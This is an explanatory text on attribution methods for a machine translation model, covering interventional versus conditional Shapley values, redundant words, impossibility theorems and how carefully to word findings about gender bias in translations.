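Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional values than by conditional ones. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they shared credit among correlated genes, including some that the fitted model had left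 out.

Someone who queries a translator wants to know about the translator, so both papers favour interventional replacements here, although these produce more unnatural inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that the interventional approach assumes that one can change each feature independently. This is reasonable for "nurse" and "doctor", but less so for "is" in "The nurse is charming", because few other words fit there and an effect of "is" alone may have little practical meaning.

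### When either of two words is enough

In "The nurse is proud of her work", "nurse" and "her" both suggest that the nurse is a woman. Suppose a translator uses the feminine "fière" for "proud" if the sentence contains either word, and the masculine "fier" otherwise. Replacing "nurse" with "teacher" still gives "fière", and so does replacing "her" with "the". The translation changes to "fier" only if both words are replaced. Replacing one word at a time therefore gives both words a score of zero, although together they fully determine the adjective's gender.

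Shapley values do detect the influence. Whichever word comes first raises the result from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word gets 0.5. But two words that work together in quite different ways can get the same values:

| How the two words act | Result with neither | First only | Second only | Both | Drop when one is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
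| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Double negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, removing either word reverses the result, yet both Shapley values are zero because the gains and losses cancel. A zero score from either method therefore doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant. The interaction is different in each of the four cases (−1, 1, 0 and 2). *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a related remedy, Shapley residuals, which can capture interactions that the values leave out.

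SOCRAT can also miss redundant words. If the variants keep each word 90% of the time, "nurse" makes a difference only in the 10% that lack "her", so its average effect is 0.10. The estimate is also very uncertain because so few variants lack both words.

An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook redundancy. They trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences by their first three numbers, which were all close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other. Replacing the first number with noise changed 1,956 of a million classifications, replacing the second changed nine, and replacing the third changed none. They conclude that the network never used the third number. But all three numbers carry the same information, so the network might use the third when the first two are uninformative. Comparing the effect of replacing the first two with that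 of replacing all three would have tested this.

Even without redundancy, if none of 30 randomly chosen replacements changes the output, the share of all possible replacements that would change it could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Mechanism, generality, training data and fairness

Knowing that "nurse" affects "charmante" doesn't show how the network produces the effect. One translation model might compute the nurse's gender and use it for every adjective, while another might have memorised common noun-adjective pairs. If both give the same output for every input, any method based on queries will give them the same scores. Janzing and colleagues list this property, called implementation invariance, among those that attribution methods should have.

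Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that SOCRAT gives "a partial view into the inner workings" of a system. That is fair in that a clear effect of "nurse" rules out any mechanism that ignores the noun. Choosing among the remaining mechanisms would require changing values inside the network and observing the effect on the output. An outsider may not know whether the effect comes from the network, since a commercial service can also apply glossaries or correction rules.

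Showing how the translator usually behaves requires testing more than one sentence. SOCRAT is meant to explain a model only near one input, and for the gender test Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose occupations and adjectives that earlier research had linked to gender stereotypes. Choosing words this way helps find examples but can't show how common they are. An analyst could instead draw 50 sentences at random from the texts people submit. If replacing the occupation changes a gendered word in 45 of them, the share across all such sentences is probably between 78% and 97%. This estimate applies only to texts of that kind and to the model version tested.

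Tracing an effect to the training data is harder still. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola knew the source of the link between "However" and the informal "tu" because they had put it into the training data. They discuss Azure's gendered translations under the heading "Bias detection in parallel corpora", but they examined Azure's output, not its corpus.

A model's behaviour can also differ from its data. If the dancer is a woman in 60% of the training sentences about charming dancers, a model that always writes the most probable form may choose the feminine every time. Much of the bias's strength would then come from the rule for choosing words, although the data would explain its direction. To establish the origin of the bias, someone would have to change the training data, retrain the model several times and check whether the effect changes, which few people outside the provider can do.

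Whether an influence is unfair depends on what the model ought to do. A model that gives medical advice should change that advice when a patient writes that she is pregnant. A model translating "nurse" into French has to choose a masculine or feminine form, so the noun's influence on that choice does not by itself prove unfairness. Showing unfairness requires specifying which outputs would be acceptable and comparing how the system treats different groups.

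A lack of influence doesn't prove fairness either. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with the other features. They point out that a model can depend on an excluded sensitive feature in the same way. If a lending model's output doesn't change with "she" in an application letter but does change with "maternity leave", a test that only swaps pronouns will miss the model's indirect dependence on gender.

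Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model never uses should get a score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) presents both sides and notes that the conditional approach requires an additional model of how the features are related. For the lending model, it would be simpler to compare decisions on real letters from women and men with similar finances, and then use queries to find the words that account for any gap.

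### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the same as if its function were the whole model. Shapley values, in the form Lundberg and Lee use, and integrated gradients have both properties.

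The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the original one, and some of the baseline lies within that range but outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The possible models include every one that behaves in a given way inside the neighbourhood and follows a simple piecewise linear function outside it.

Suppose a user must decide from a score whether a model is flat or rising near the input. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in the two cases, each for the model where that probability is lowest. Under these assumptions, their sum can't exceed 1, the same as for a coin toss.

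A feature's score can change even when the model's behavior near the input stays the same. Suppose a model has one numerical feature, and the score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. The output is a constant 0.5 near the input, and half of the baseline lies further away. If the output also averages 0.5 over that half, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If it averages −1.5 there, the baseline average is −0.5 and the score is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Someone could therefore deliberately build a model for which such explanations are misleading.

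The theorem doesn't apply to SOCRAT or LIME, because neither guarantees that its scores add up as completeness requires. It also doesn't apply to Shapley values that treat each word only as present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with "more than a few distinct values", but presence has only two. The double negative example still shows that these Shapley values can be zero for words that matter.

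The theorem comes closer to applying when the feature is the choice of word at a position, because there are thousands of possibilities. A Shapley value for "nurse" that averages over many replacements doesn't show what replacing it with "midwife" would do. Integrated gradients on word vectors, which He and colleagues used for translation, fit the theorem's assumptions best because the vectors are continuous. But they tested their scores by blanking out or replacing whole words, which doesn't show how the model responds to small changes in a vector.

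The result is about guarantees for every model in a broad class, so a method could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on text. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's method) and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly all the tests. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

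Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose defining the question precisely and querying the model many times. For example, to test whether a feature matters, one can try random values for it and report an effect if any of them changes the output by more than a set amount. If 10% of the possible replacements for a word change a deterministic translator's output, 22 random tries have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Larger questions can require many more queries. For ten numerical features, they estimate that detecting a small effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000.

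*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the Rashomon property, which broadly means that equally good models can rely on different features. For "The nurse is proud of her work", one training run might produce a translator that relies on "nurse" and another might produce one that relies on "her". This doesn't prevent an analyst from explaining one fixed translator, but the ranking may change when the translator is updated.

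### Wording a finding

The sentences below use invented figures. Each is worded for a particular kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 translations of "The nurse is charming" and 100 with other nouns drawn at random | "Replacing 'nurse' lowered the share of translations with 'charmante' from 90% to 30% (95% interval for the drop: 49 to 71 points)." | "The translator has learned that nurses are women." |
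| 100 variants from an autoencoder | "'Charmante' appeared more often when the variant kept 'nurse', but other words changed too." | "'Nurse' caused 'charmante'." |
| 30 replacements of "her", none of which changed the adjective | "Replacing 'her' alone had no effect in 30 attempts. We did not replace 'her' and 'nurse' together." | "The translator ignores 'her'." |
| 50 sentences drawn at random from September's requests | "In 45 of 50 sentences, replacing the occupation changed a gendered word." | "The translator discriminates against women." |

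Calling the first result a correlation would understate it. The analyst chose the replacement nouns at random and kept the rest of the sentence the same, so the drop is an effect of replacing "nurse", even if nobody knows how the network produces it.
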